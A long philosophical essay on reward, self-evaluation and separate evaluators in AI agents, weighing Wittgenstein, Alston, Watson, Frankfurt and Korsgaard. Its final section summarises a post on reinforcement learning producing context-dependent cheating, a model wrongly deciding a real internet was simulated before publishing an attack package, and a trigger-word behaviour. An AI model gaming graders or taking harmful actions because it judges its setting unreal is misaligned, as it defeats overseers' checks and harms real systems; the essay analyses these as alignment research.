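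One answer is that reward consists of innate signals triggered by food, sex, injury and the like. This meets the first demand well. When a mouse hears a sound and then gets cheese, the cheese triggers a reward signal, and the mouse learns to value the sound. But if these signals are also what people ultimately aim at, then science and love are only ways of getting more of them, and the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produced them. De Font-Reaulx points out that people see such behaviour, for example compulsively scrolling through bad news, as a problem, and can resist it when they think about it.

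The other answer is that reward consists of achieving acquired goals, such as proving a theorem or seeing one's children do well. This fits what people say they want, but people presumably learn such goals, and learning already requires something to aim at. Proving a theorem is also nothing like the simple signal from which a mouse learns about cheese.

LeCun's design resembles the first answer because its innate costs both train the critic and define the agent's purpose. Silver and Sutton's design resembles the second, but their agent avoids the regress because a user supplies its goal, whereas people have no user to do this for them.

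De Font-Reaulx's own solution is the view from the previous section that rewards are evidence about a hidden quantity the mind tries to achieve, which he calls basic value. He compares learning about basic value to seeing how far away an object is. The pattern of light on the retina changes the estimate, but the estimate is about the object, not the retina. Similarly, someone who comes to love mathematics has revised an estimate of where basic value lies, rather than acquired a new ultimate goal. A reward signal from pressing a button is like an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know its cause.

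Ordinary temporal-difference learning can still work on this account if the signals are right on average. Suppose a meal has a basic value of 0.5 and produces a signal of 0 or 1 with equal probability. Over many meals, the estimate will settle around 0.5. But if a sugary drink has a basic value of 0.2 and always produces a signal of 0.9, the estimate will approach 0.9, and further drinks won't correct it. De Font-Reaulx acknowledges this kind of failure, using an example in which healthy eating is the true target and sugar is the signal.

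A person could correct the estimate by reading about nutrition, but only if they already took health to be a sign of basic value. If innate signals are the original evidence, it is not obvious where that assumption would come from. De Font-Reaulx says that basic value is defined by its role in regulating motivation and need not correspond to anything in the world. His example is Kurt, who tries to maximise holiness. We can explain everything Kurt does even if nothing is holy, but then it is hard to say what would make one of his reward signals misleading and another accurate. De Font-Reaulx treats what could make such estimates accurate as a separate question.

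## Whether an agent can be the standard for its own success

De Font-Reaulx left open what could make an estimate of value accurate. The same question arises for an agent that judges its own success. Models rewarded according to their own judgements often did badly in long training runs, but researchers could check those judgements against correct answers or outside scores. If an agent's own judgement were the only standard, it is unclear whether it could be right or wrong.

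### Wittgenstein's diary

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines keeping a diary of a sensation. Whenever he has the sensation, he writes "S" in a calendar. He can't define S in words, so he tries to give the sign a meaning by concentrating on the sensation as he writes. When he later has a feeling and writes "S" again, he can rely only on his impression that the feeling is the same. He concludes in section 258 that "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", and that we therefore can't talk about "right" here.

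One reply is that he could consult his memory of the first occasion. In section 265, Wittgenstein considers someone who isn't sure he remembers when a train leaves, so he tries to picture the timetable page. The picture can confirm his memory of the departure time only if the picture can be tested too. Without such a test, Wittgenstein says, the person might as well buy several copies of the morning paper to check that its reports are true.

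The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* reads the diary argument as a doubt about whether the diarist gave "S" a definite meaning in the first place, though it grants that every reading is controversial. A memory has to be of something that existed independently of it, and remembering can't create that thing afterwards. Many readers have instead taken the argument to be that memory is unreliable, but it would then count equally against ordinary language, since people also misremember public things.

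The argument therefore applies to the repair agent only if success is whatever the agent calls success. In that case its verdict can't be false, so calling it correct adds nothing. But if success means that the program computes medians, the agent can judge its own work and be wrong. It can check whether the program returns 2.5 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4, just as a traveller can check a memory against the printed timetable, so no second judge is necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about a person isolated from birth, who could still use signs correctly because he lives in a world that doesn't depend on his impressions.

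An agent can choose its own goals. Someone who decides to run ten kilometres by June has set the standard herself, but the length of the road determines whether she meets it. She would lack a standard only if any distance that felt like ten kilometres counted. Wittgenstein gives a similar example of a man who says he knows how tall he is and lays his hand on top of his head to prove it.

In another of Wittgenstein's cases, the diarist discovers that his blood pressure rises whenever he has the sensation he calls S. He can now report a rise without an instrument, so the sign is useful. But it no longer matters whether he recognised the sensation correctly, because his blood pressure makes the report true or false. LaSeR's one-token verdicts got their meaning in much the same way, when training tied them to an answer checker's marks.

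### A gauge that confirms itself

Self-checking can also fail when there plainly is a fact to get right. The standard example, which Jonathan Vogel published in 2000, concerns a driver called Roxanne. As Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, retells it, she has never checked whether her petrol gauge works. She reads it many times and reasons in the same way each time:

1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full.
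3. So the gauge is right on this occasion.

After many readings, she concludes that the gauge has always been right and is therefore reliable. It is reliable, but she hasn't tested it, because her only evidence that each reading was right came from the gauge itself.

Suppose Roxanne begins by thinking that the gauge is equally likely to be good or broken. Her method produces a perfect record in both cases, so the record doesn't change the odds. Now suppose she measures the fuel with an accurate dipstick. If a good gauge agrees with the dipstick 95% of the time and a broken one 30% of the time, three agreements in a row multiply the odds that the gauge is good by (0.95/0.30)³, or about 32, which raises the probability from 50% to 97%. The dipstick provides evidence because a broken gauge would probably have disagreed with it at least once.

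Titelbaum calls Roxanne's procedure a "no-lose investigation" because it might support her conclusion but could never count against it. He compares her to a king who wants to know whether a jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to describe his conquests truthfully if he has had any and to invent convincing ones if he hasn't. The king learns nothing from the stories, however good they are.

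Philosophers disagree about which of Roxanne's steps is wrong. The problem doesn't come from generalising from many readings, because if she knew that the gauge was either always right or always wrong, the same reasoning would "prove" it reliable after one reading. Titelbaum credits Stewart Cohen's 2002 paper with showing that the problem affects many theories of justification. Cohen concluded that it arises whenever a theory lets a source justify beliefs before the person has any reason to think the source is reliable.

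The obvious remedy, requiring that reason first, would mean that people had to know perception is reliable before they could learn anything by perceiving. It is hard to see how they could find that out without using perception. *Frictional Coherentism* (Wright, 2011) presents the choice as a dilemma, because people seem to need knowledge before they can gain any if the requirement holds, and Roxanne's reasoning seems to work if it doesn't.

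Vogel's answer was to forbid using a rule of reasoning to establish its own reliability. Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, tests this on someone who checks his colour vision by looking at coloured cards. When a card looks red, he concludes that it is red and counts this as a success. Cohen objects that the ban would also block the belief that the card is red, since that belief comes from the rule and supports the conclusion that the rule is reliable. People could then not trust their eyes at all. Jonathan Weisberg proposed instead that the evidence a person starts with must support the conclusion. According to Cohen, someone could then know that a card looks red and is red without knowing that its apparent colour matches its real one.

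### Trust that no test can replace

William Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, accepts some of this circularity. Suppose you believe there is a goldfinch outside the window and I want to know whether you are right. I can look for myself, ask someone else or examine a photograph, but each check requires somebody to use their senses. Alston calls a source of belief "basic" if every otherwise good argument for its reliability takes some of its premises from that source. He thinks perception, memory and reasoning are plausible examples.

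Suppose a survey of perceptual beliefs finds 97% of them true, and we conclude that perception is reliable. Anyone who accepts the premises already assumes this conclusion in practice, though it isn't one of the premises. Alston argues that the survey can still justify the conclusion, provided that perceptual beliefs can be justified without prior proof that perception is reliable. If every justified belief needed a further justified belief that its source was reliable, that belief would need another, and so on. He concludes that we have to stop somewhere, and asks why we shouldn't stop at the beginning. He admits that the survey couldn't rationally persuade anyone who really doubted their senses.

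This is a good defence of trusting one's faculties as a whole, but it doesn't help Roxanne much. Her gauge isn't a basic source, because she can check it with a dipstick. The defence also doesn't justify relying on a model's verdict about a program that someone could run.

Trusting the senses also differs from her procedure because the senses can contradict each other. A stick in water looks bent but feels straight. Cohen grants that even the colour-card test could fail, for instance if the colours seemed unstable, so passing it is slight evidence that the person's vision is reliable. But someone to whom red things always looked green would also pass. Similarly, a model that compares its own answers can detect inconsistencies, but it may never detect a mistake that it makes every time.

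### Who evaluates the evaluator?

A second system can judge the first, but it may also be wrong. DeepSeekMath-V2 used a meta-verifier to check the verifier's objections, and the meta-verifier in turn relied on mathematicians' scores. Adding another checker would only have raised the same question about that checker. Designers can try to end this regress by appealing to a fact, to coherence, or to several judges that correct one another.

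A fact is the simplest place to stop. If the repaired program returns 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4, it is wrong whatever anyone thinks. Nobody has to ask whether the output is biased, because it isn't a verdict. Somebody still has to read it, as Alston would point out, and somebody has to choose tests that include such lists.

When there is no such fact to consult, an agent might accept the verdicts that best fit its other beliefs. Contradictions reveal mistakes, since an agent that approves both a repair and a proof that the repair fails must be wrong about at least one of them. Consistency is much weaker evidence, because a model that gives every problem the same answer is perfectly consistent, and some majority-vote training ended in roughly that state. Consistency becomes persuasive when the beliefs come from different sources. If a car's fuel gauge, a dipstick and the distance driven since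 the last fill-up all indicate the same fuel level, a broken gauge could match the other two only by coincidence.

Mutual correction uses the same principle with several judges. For some questions, their agreement may be the standard. An explanation that all its intended readers find clear is clear. Saul Kripke gave agreement a still larger role. In his interpretation of Wittgenstein, a person means addition by "plus" if the community judges that they have passed its test for using the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this interpretation. Wittgenstein wrote that people agree in the language they use, which he distinguished from agreement in opinions. The readers' agreement therefore can't settle whether the explanation identifies the real cause of the bug, because they could all be mistaken.

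Judges can sometimes measure one another's accuracy without an answer key. Suppose three judges give yes-or-no verdicts and are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, with unrelated errors. The first two agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of cases. The first and third agree in 66% of cases, and the second and third in 62%. Let c be twice the agreement rate minus 1, which gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24 for the three pairs. If p₁ is the first judge's accuracy, then

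(2p₁ − 1)² = c₁₂c₁₃/c₂₃ = 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64,

so p₁ is 0.9. The same method recovers the other two.

This also requires some basic trust, because it works only if we assume that the judges are better than chance. Judges who were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree with each other exactly as often as judges who were right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, so we can't tell from the agreement rates which group we have.

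The method also fails when judges share errors. Suppose two of them are exact copies that are right 70% of the time, and the third is independent and right 90% of the time. The copies always agree with each other, and each agrees with the third judge in 66% of cases. The formula then puts the copies' accuracy at 100% and the best judge's at 66%.

### Independent errors

Suppose an actor makes an error on 20% of its tasks, and a judge accepts all good work and catches 80% of the errors. Errors then get through on 20% × 20% = 4% of tasks. If the judge can't detect half of the actor's errors and catches 80% of the rest, the errors it can't detect make up 10% of tasks and it misses another 2%, so 12% get through.

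Adding more judges of the second kind hardly helps. Two of them would let 10.4% through, and no number of them would bring the figure below 10%. A single judge that caught only 60% of errors but had no blind spot would let 8% through. Two independent judges that each caught 80% would let 0.8% through.

A useful judge has to respond to the quality of the work, and its failures must not coincide with the actor's. Independence alone isn't enough, because a judge that rejected half of all work at random would have errors unrelated to the actor's, but a fifth of the work it accepted would still be wrong.

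Separate weights can help an evaluator avoid sharing its policy's errors, but they don't guarantee it. Anthropic's web-application evaluator had the same weights as the generator but caught some of the generator's errors by using the finished program. Two reward models on different machines may share more errors than that evaluator and generator if they learned from the same human comparisons.

Suppose those comparisons favour the wrong answer in 5% of cases, perhaps because people were impressed by confident wording. Suppose also that each judge, through chance differences in its training, departs from what the comparisons taught in 10% of cases. A single judge is then wrong in 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14% of cases. The table compares majority votes by such judges with votes by judges of equal accuracy whose errors are unrelated:

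| Number of judges | Wrong verdicts, same source | Wrong verdicts, unrelated errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 14% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 2.2% |
| Very many | 5% | Almost none |

Adding judges from the same source removes chance errors but not errors in the comparisons. Similarly, a second copy of Wittgenstein's newspaper might reveal a smudge in the first, but it would contain the same reporting mistakes.

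Agreement can make the weaker panel look better, because two judges from the same source agree in 82% of these cases, while two with unrelated errors agree in 76%. A test set drawn from the same comparisons would not reveal the problem either, because each judge would score 90% on it while being right 86% of the time. A very large panel would score almost 100% while being wrong in one case out of twenty.

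## Whether a separate evaluator divides the agent

An evaluator catches more of a policy's errors when its own errors are unrelated to them. That independence also makes it look less like part of the agent. Suppose the repair agent's developers train its evaluator on different data, and only they can change its standard. A sceptic could then describe the system as a tool with a supervisor attached. We can write this integration objection as an argument:

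1. An action is an agent's own only if it issues from the agent's own assessment of what to do.
2. An evaluator that learns apart from the policy and answers to other people is not the agent's own.
3. A system that acts on such an evaluator's assessments therefore doesn't act on its own assessment.
4. So the system is a mechanism under supervision and not one agent.

The argument is unclear about what "the agent" refers to. If it is the policy, the evaluator may well be someone else's, but the policy could still be one agent working under supervision, as an employee does. If it is the whole system, the evaluator is one of its parts, and separate training alone doesn't show that its assessments belong to someone else. Either way, the argument needs an account of what makes an assessment one's own, and philosophers have developed several for people.

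### Acting against one's own judgement

The claim that every action issues from the agent's own assessment is too strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several levels of action, from the goal-directed movement of a spider to the autonomous acts of a self-conscious person. A spider walks, presumably without judging whether walking is worthwhile. People also do things they judge worthless. In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) describes a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet, though he sees nothing good in doing so. If he did it anyway, it would still be his action, and the opponent would rightly blame him.

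The claim is more plausible if it covers only free or self-governed action. But it then requires an agent that can judge one way and be motivated to act another, which already involves some internal division.

Plato thought people were divided in this way. In the *Republic*, he considers a thirsty person who refuses to drink, and argues that the part of the soul that draws the person towards the water can't be the part that holds them back. In a passage of the *Phaedrus* that Watson quotes, everyone has an innate desire for pleasure and an acquired judgement about what is best, so the evaluating part has a different origin from the part it evaluates. Desire and judgement sometimes agree and sometimes conflict. Plato calls it temperance when judgement rules and wantonness when desire does.

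Watson draws the division more exactly, between a person's valuational system and their motivational system. The first is the set of considerations that, together with factual beliefs, yields judgements about the best thing to do. The second is whatever moves the person to act. The two overlap, because valuing something involves wanting it to some degree, but they needn't coincide. A person acts freely when their judgement about what is best also determines what they do. A kleptomaniac's thefts are intentional but unfree, because the desire to steal moves them regardless of what they value.

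The repair agent can have a similar mismatch. Suppose it keeps its evaluator after training, and the evaluator gives editing the faulty function a 70% chance of leading to a working repair and editing another function a 10% chance. If the policy still edits the other function in six out of ten attempts, the system's choices conflict with its assessment. Apart from its random exploration, a Q-learning agent can't have this particular conflict, because it acts on the same values it uses to assess actions. Watson makes a comparable point about God and animals. God, as traditionally conceived, is moved only by judgement, and animals, as people normally think of them, only by appetite and passion, so neither can suffer from weakness of will.

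For Watson, having two sources of motivation isn't a defect in itself. It makes weakness of will possible, but it also lets a person criticise a desire. The two sources don't always conflict. People value meals partly because they get hungry, and many would feel a loss if tasteless capsules replaced both hunger and food.

### Does a higher judge speak for the agent?

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) proposed a different structure, one of desires about desires. In Sider's summary, *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, a person's will is the desire that succeeds in producing action, and a second-order volition is a desire for a particular desire to be one's will. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants his desire to abstain to prevail. When he takes the drug, he acts on a will he doesn't want. A wanton has no second-order volitions and doesn't care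 which desire prevails.

Frankfurt explains how someone can take sides in an inner conflict, but Watson asks why the higher-order desire should count as the person's own side. A person could be indifferent to which of his second-order desires won, just as the wanton is indifferent to which first-order desire wins. Adding more desires is then "just to increase the number of contenders". Frankfurt answers that a decisive commitment to one desire leaves no further question to ask at any higher level. Watson replies that if this means only that the person stops asking, the stopping point is arbitrary. If commitment is what matters, a person could commit to an action without having a desire about desires.

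The regress of evaluators arises here too, but the question is now whether an evaluator's standard is the agent's own, rather than whether it is accurate. Adding a second evaluator to review the first doesn't make the second evaluator's standard the agent's own.

Most evaluators for AI systems don't resemble Frankfurt's higher-order volitions. The repair agent's critic estimates which edit is more likely to work, not which of the agent's motives should win. Watson's account is a closer match. He thinks people usually begin by asking which course of action is most worth pursuing, and their answer leads them to want one desire to prevail.

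### Whose standard is it?

Another part of the integration objection is that an evaluator isn't the agent's own if it is learned separately from the policy and answers to others. The separate learning seems to matter little, because people acquire much of their judgement from parents and teachers, and someone who learned honesty from her grandmother can still be honest by her own standard.

The important question may be whether the agent now endorses what it learned. Watson describes a person whose upbringing left a strong aversion to divorce, which persists even though the person sees no justification for staying married. The aversion comes with guilt and sounds like an evaluation ("divorce is wicked"), but it isn't one of the person's values. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends they would put forward, in a cool moment and without self-deception, as defining a good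 and defensible life.

An ordinary critic clearly fails this test, because it produces a number and can't put forward or defend a principle. A language model that writes out its judgements comes closer, although writing down a principle doesn't show that the model acts on it. Watson requires values to have considerable influence on motivation. If a reviewer's verdicts never affected what an agent did, they would not count as the agent's values, even if the reviewer and the agent ran on the same weights.

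Agreement between evaluator and policy isn't enough either. A model that gives all its work full marks will never act against its own assessments, whatever it does. In self-governed action, the judgement must guide the action. Developers could test for this by changing the evidence behind a verdict. If new evidence that an edit will fail leads the agent to rate the edit as bad and then abandon it, the assessment has some influence. If the agent still rates the edit highly and submits it, the verdict isn't guiding the action.

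Supervision by others doesn't automatically stop an action from being the agent's own either. Frankfurt devised cases in which a person acts for his own reasons, although, as Greenspan describes them, other causes would have produced the same result. Suppose the developers install a filter that replaces any bad repair with a correct one from their files. A good repair passes through unchanged and is as much the agent's work as it would be without the filter, but when the filter replaces a repair, the submitted program is the developers' work. The same system could therefore produce both kinds of output.

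Training differs from this filter because it shapes the assessment itself. A defender of the objection could say that the problem is the developers' continuing control, since they can later rewrite the evaluator without giving the agent any reason. This seems to be the best version of the objection, and it conflicts with the safety requirement that the agent have no control over the evaluator.

But people don't have complete control over their standards either. Watson points out that a person can reject one set of principles only from the standpoint of others she still accepts. Someone who rejected all of them at once would have no standpoint from which to judge. Ownership might therefore require only that the agent can contest a verdict by giving reasons. For example, the repair agent might show that a test expects the wrong median for the list 1, 2, 3, 4, and the developers might correct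 the test. The agent would then have some influence over its standard but couldn't set it at will.

### Finding the agent among its parts

David Velleman's *What Happens When Someone Acts?* (1992) argues that people can feel alienated even from their values, so a person's values can't simply stand in for the person. Velleman begins from the standard account of action, in which a desire and a belief cause a person's behaviour. This account seems to leave something out, because someone who makes a cruel remark may say that it was her resentment speaking, not her. Her resentment and beliefs caused the remark, but she doesn't recognise herself in it. *Agency and Alienation* quotes Velleman's description of the problem as "finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind".

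Velleman proposes that one motive, the desire to act in accordance with reasons, plays the agent's role. It adds its force to whichever other motives the reasons favour. A person can question any of those other motives, but questioning them involves looking for reasons. She therefore can't set aside the desire to act in accordance with reasons without giving up her capacity to act as an agent.

One difficulty is that the desire seems to need two different contents. If it is a desire to act for the best reasons, it can settle conflicts between motives, but people can lose it and still be agents. If it is only a desire to act for some reason, agents may be unable to lose it, but it can't settle a conflict between two motives that each provide a reason.

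In an actor-critic system, the component closest to this role may be the update rule, rather than the actor or the critic, because it makes actions that did better than expected more likely. The update rule isn't a motive, though, and it belongs to the developers' training program. An agent that keeps its evaluator after training needs something else to fill this role, such as AlphaGo Zero's search. A policy that runs alone after training has no separate component that fills it.

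*Agency and Alienation* argues that it is a mistake to look for a smaller agent inside a human being, because the agent is the whole human being, with capacities such as raising an arm at will. In its example, Jane learns all about the electrochemical events that happen when an arm rises, from an account that never mentions a person. She would understand how the arm moves but couldn't find anyone moving it.

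This is a good reason not to treat the critic as a judge in its own right or the policy as the "real" agent. But it doesn't settle the integration objection, because the repair system lacks the fairly clear boundary that a human being has. Before we can credit a repair to the whole system, we need to know whether that system includes the evaluator, the test server or the engineers who maintain them.

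For Christine Korsgaard, whether an agent is divided depends on how its parts work together. *Self-constitution in the ethics of Plato and Kant* (Korsgaard, 2008) contrasts two models of the soul. In the "Combat Model", which she attributes to Hume, reason and passion are independent forces struggling for control. In the "Constitutional Model", they have different jobs in producing an action. On this model, an action belongs to the person when it comes from the constitution as a whole, and good deliberation unifies the person deliberating. Her 2009 book *Self-constitution* develops the account further.

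A city gives a rough picture of the difference. If an assembly debates a proposal for war, approves it and sends out the army, the city has gone to war, even if many citizens voted against it. If a mob seizes the weapons and attacks a neighbouring city, some citizens have acted but the city hasn't.

Watson takes from Plato the idea of independent sources of motivation, whereas Korsgaard thinks this idea belongs to the rival model. They disagree less about the value of having distinct parts. For Watson, the parts make both self-criticism and weakness of will possible, and an agent goes wrong when desire moves her against her judgement. For Korsgaard, a constitution organises different roles, and an agent goes wrong when she fails to act as a whole.

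On her model, a settled procedure for using the evaluator's verdicts would do more to unify a system than shared weights would. Anthropic's web-building system had such a procedure because it used fixed thresholds. The research agents that could discount their reviewer had a much weaker one.

Korsgaard's account has trouble with wrongdoing. If good deliberation is what unifies a person, a badly chosen action may not come from the whole person, so it's hard to see why she is fully responsible for it. The philosopher Fritz McDonald argued in 2010 that Korsgaard doesn't adequately allow for responsibility for immoral or imprudent actions, and recommended that Kantians consider Frankfurt's approach. *Defective Actions and Tyrannical Souls* makes a related objection, that her account can't explain evil actions and evil people. The same problem could arise in a repair system. If its evaluator rewarded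 hidden bugs and its policy planted them efficiently, the parts would work together very well, so this kind of functional unity is no evidence that a system's aims are good.

### Four kinds of unity

"One agent" can mean several things. A system has unity of parts if it consists of a single component, and unity of control if one procedure settles what it does. It has unity of aims over time if it pursues the same ends from one occasion to the next, and unity of responsibility if a single party can answer for its actions. For a repair agent whose separate critic runs only during training, these come apart:

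| Kind of unity | During training | After training, with the critic deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | Two networks | One network |
| Control | The policy chooses every action, while the update rule changes the policy | The policy chooses every action |
| Aims over time | The reward is constant, but the policy's behaviour changes | The weights are constant, but behaviour may vary with context |
| Responsibility | The developers answer for the reward and the updates | The developers still do, and the agent may be able to explain and correct a repair |

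The number of networks in a system is a poor measure of how many agents it contains. Deleting the critic leaves one network instead of two but doesn't change the system's actions. If having separate parts made the system less of an agent, developers could make it more of one just by deleting the critic, which seems wrong.

Control is more relevant, and by that measure the system is fairly unified even during training, since the critic never chooses an edit. It would be less unified if the critic and the policy could both edit the program and kept undoing each other's changes. When an agent searches with its evaluator, the policy and the evaluator both contribute to each choice, but one procedure still combines their outputs.

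How an agent's aims change over time depends on more than the number of evaluators. A fixed reward gives training a constant target, though an early policy may be far from pursuing it. Changing the reward halfway through training could turn the policy towards a new aim, even if the same network did all the evaluating.

Responsibility is the least unified of the four. Developers chose the tests and the reward, so they are responsible if the test suite has no lists of even length. The finished agent might be able to explain why it made an edit and correct it after a complaint, which is part of what people mean by responsibility. But it can't compensate the user, and it may not make sense to blame it. A system can have a single control procedure while several parties share responsibility for the results, as many companies do.

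### Why behaviour doesn't reveal the split

Watson admits that the difference between valuing and merely wanting is hard to draw in behavioural terms. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a related result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They represent an agent by a reward R, which describes what the agent wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's skills and biases. An observer who sees the policy π has to find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

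Any reward can be paired with a planner that produces the policy π. The proof defines a planner that produces π whatever reward it receives. The observer in this proof already knows the whole policy, so watching the agent in more situations wouldn't help identify the reward.

For instance, suppose the repair agent always fixes the program. All these descriptions predict exactly the same behaviour:

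| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| 1 for a working program, 0 for a broken one | Chooses what its reward ranks highest |
| −1 for a working program, 0 for a broken one | Chooses what its reward ranks lowest |
| 0 for everything | Follows a fixed habit, whatever the reward |
| 1 for each action the agent in fact takes, 0 for any other | Chooses the highest immediate reward |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest description doesn't solve the problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair of reward and planner. Reversing the signs of both takes only a short extra instruction. If a sensible pair needs 1,000 bits and the instruction needs 20, the reversed pair needs between 980 and 1,020. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish an agent that wants working programs from one that wants broken programs and always plans against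 its own wishes.

The last two descriptions in the table do at least as well. A short program can construct either of them from the policy, so both are close in length to the shortest possible pair. The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could give any chosen pair a very short code. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible description of a human is much longer than these, because it has to specify exactly how biased people are in each situation.

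The mistake could be serious, because whatever a helper does, some reward that fits the observed behaviour makes its choice at least half as bad as the worst possible one. Yet people often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone can't supply these.

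The result concerns inference from behaviour, so it doesn't show that the split between evaluator and policy is unreal. Developers can also inspect an artificial agent's internals. If it plans with a separate value network, they can raise that network's score for one edit and see whether the agent becomes more likely to choose it. An increase would show that the network affects choices as an evaluator should.

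Some interpretation remains even then. LeCun's agent minimises a cost where other agents maximise a reward, and changing the sign converts one design into the other. The sign-reversed description in the table has the same mathematical form as a cost minimiser. We can't tell from the network's numbers alone whether a high score marks something the agent wants or something it avoids. We have to look at how the planner uses the scores and adopt a convention about what wanting means.

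Inspecting an agent helps less once its critic is gone. Two repair agents could in principle have identical weights even though one learned with a critic and the other from group averages. Neither would now contain a critic, so the integration objection would have to be about how an agent learned.

### Agents assembled from parts

An agent needs goals, an understanding of its situation, the ability to plan and the means to act. These don't have to come from the same source. A doctor treating a patient in a coma tries to follow the patient's wishes while supplying the knowledge, the plan and the treatment. A company may take its goal from its shareholders, its strategy from a board and its knowledge of the market from employees or consultants. We still say that the company bought a factory or broke a contract.

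The repair system can work in the same way. A user supplies the goal, a language model plans the edits, an editor and an interpreter carry them out, and a separate evaluator checks the result. A component can plan for a goal it doesn't have, just as someone who wants to secure her house can work out how a burglar would break in.

Separate parts are easier to test and replace, but they also have drawbacks. Information must pass between them, and an evaluator that never received the user's instructions may reject what the user asked for. Parts that developed together may also work better than parts from different sources. Aggarwal and colleagues' judge, for example, worked better with the policy it had learned from. A planning component may have its own goals, perhaps because strong general planning is hard to train without them, and these goals could distort its plans. When the system fails,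 the supplier of each part can blame another supplier.

These examples show that one agent's functions can be split among separate parts, but not that every collection of such parts is one agent. Board members and consultants are agents themselves. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested treating something as an agent when attributing beliefs and desires to it makes it easier to predict. By this test, the number of agents depends on how the parts behave towards each other, and could differ even if the weights and wiring were the same. If the policy uses the evaluator's verdicts to make programs work, we can predict what both will do from a single aim. If the policy only seeks high grades, and so looks for broken programs that the evaluator will pass, we need a separate aim for each.

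### One network with several characters

A single network might also lack unified aims. The online post *RL creates split personas* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can give a language model different characters in different contexts. Earlier training gives the model the general character of a helpful assistant. If some later training tasks reward cheating, an update on one of them could make the model slightly more willing to cheat in general, and also more willing to cheat on similar tasks. Training on other tasks cancels much of the general change but leaves part of the specific one. The model then behaves well in most situations but cheats in those that resemble the tasks that rewarded it.

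An average could easily hide this. If a model never cheats in conversation but cheats on 60% of difficult programming tasks, and these make up 5% of a test, its overall cheating rate is only 3%.

In this account, a character includes beliefs as well as values. The post's main example comes from Anthropic's report on a security evaluation in which its model Claude Mythos 5 had access to the real internet. The model noted that if the internet was real, publishing a certain software package would be an attack and not acceptable. It then decided it was in a simulation because it didn't recognise the authorities that had certified its connections as secure, although they were genuine. The post suggests that training could encourage this conclusion. If attacks in realistic environments sometimes earn a reward and never a penalty, and honest solutions are harder to find, a model gains nothing in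 training by deciding its surroundings are real.

*RL creates split personas* offers no new experiments and calls its account "far from being proven". It draws on earlier findings of misbehaviour that appears only in certain contexts, and on recent hacking incidents. A rival explanation is that the model has one character that tries to please whoever grades the task, and that different tasks suggest different graders. This would explain why some models write more about graders as training goes on. It fits less well with a model that has learned to give one-word answers whenever a prompt contains the word "banana", since the model probably doesn't imagine a grader who wants that. The post allows that both explanations may be right about different kinds of misbehaviour.

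If the account is correct, a system can have a single network and a single control procedure while its aims change with the situation. This kind of division doesn't require a separate evaluator. It is closer to a case that worried Watson, in which a desire colours a person's judgement only while the desire is present. Before and afterwards, the person sees that the judgement is wrong, and may decide when calm to guard against such desires. Watson also suspected that "to have more than one standpoint is to have none" when the division is severe enough.

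A separate evaluator might provide something like the cool moment. It could see the proposed action and the evidence about the network connection, but not the long attempt that led up to them, and decide whether the internet was real before the agent published anything. Some commenters on *RL creates split personas* suggest that the model itself might do this. One reports, from informal experience, that models often answer honestly when someone interrupts them while they are cheating to ask whether they are doing what they should. Another proposes training a model to behave as it predicts it would, since misbehaving models generally predict that they will behave well.

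A separate evaluator would not help if it had learned from the same faulty rewards, because it too might conclude that realistic surroundings were a simulation. But a better-trained evaluator could hold the agent to one standard across situations where the policy alone would apply different ones. Separating the evaluator would then make the system's aims more unified, even though it added a part.
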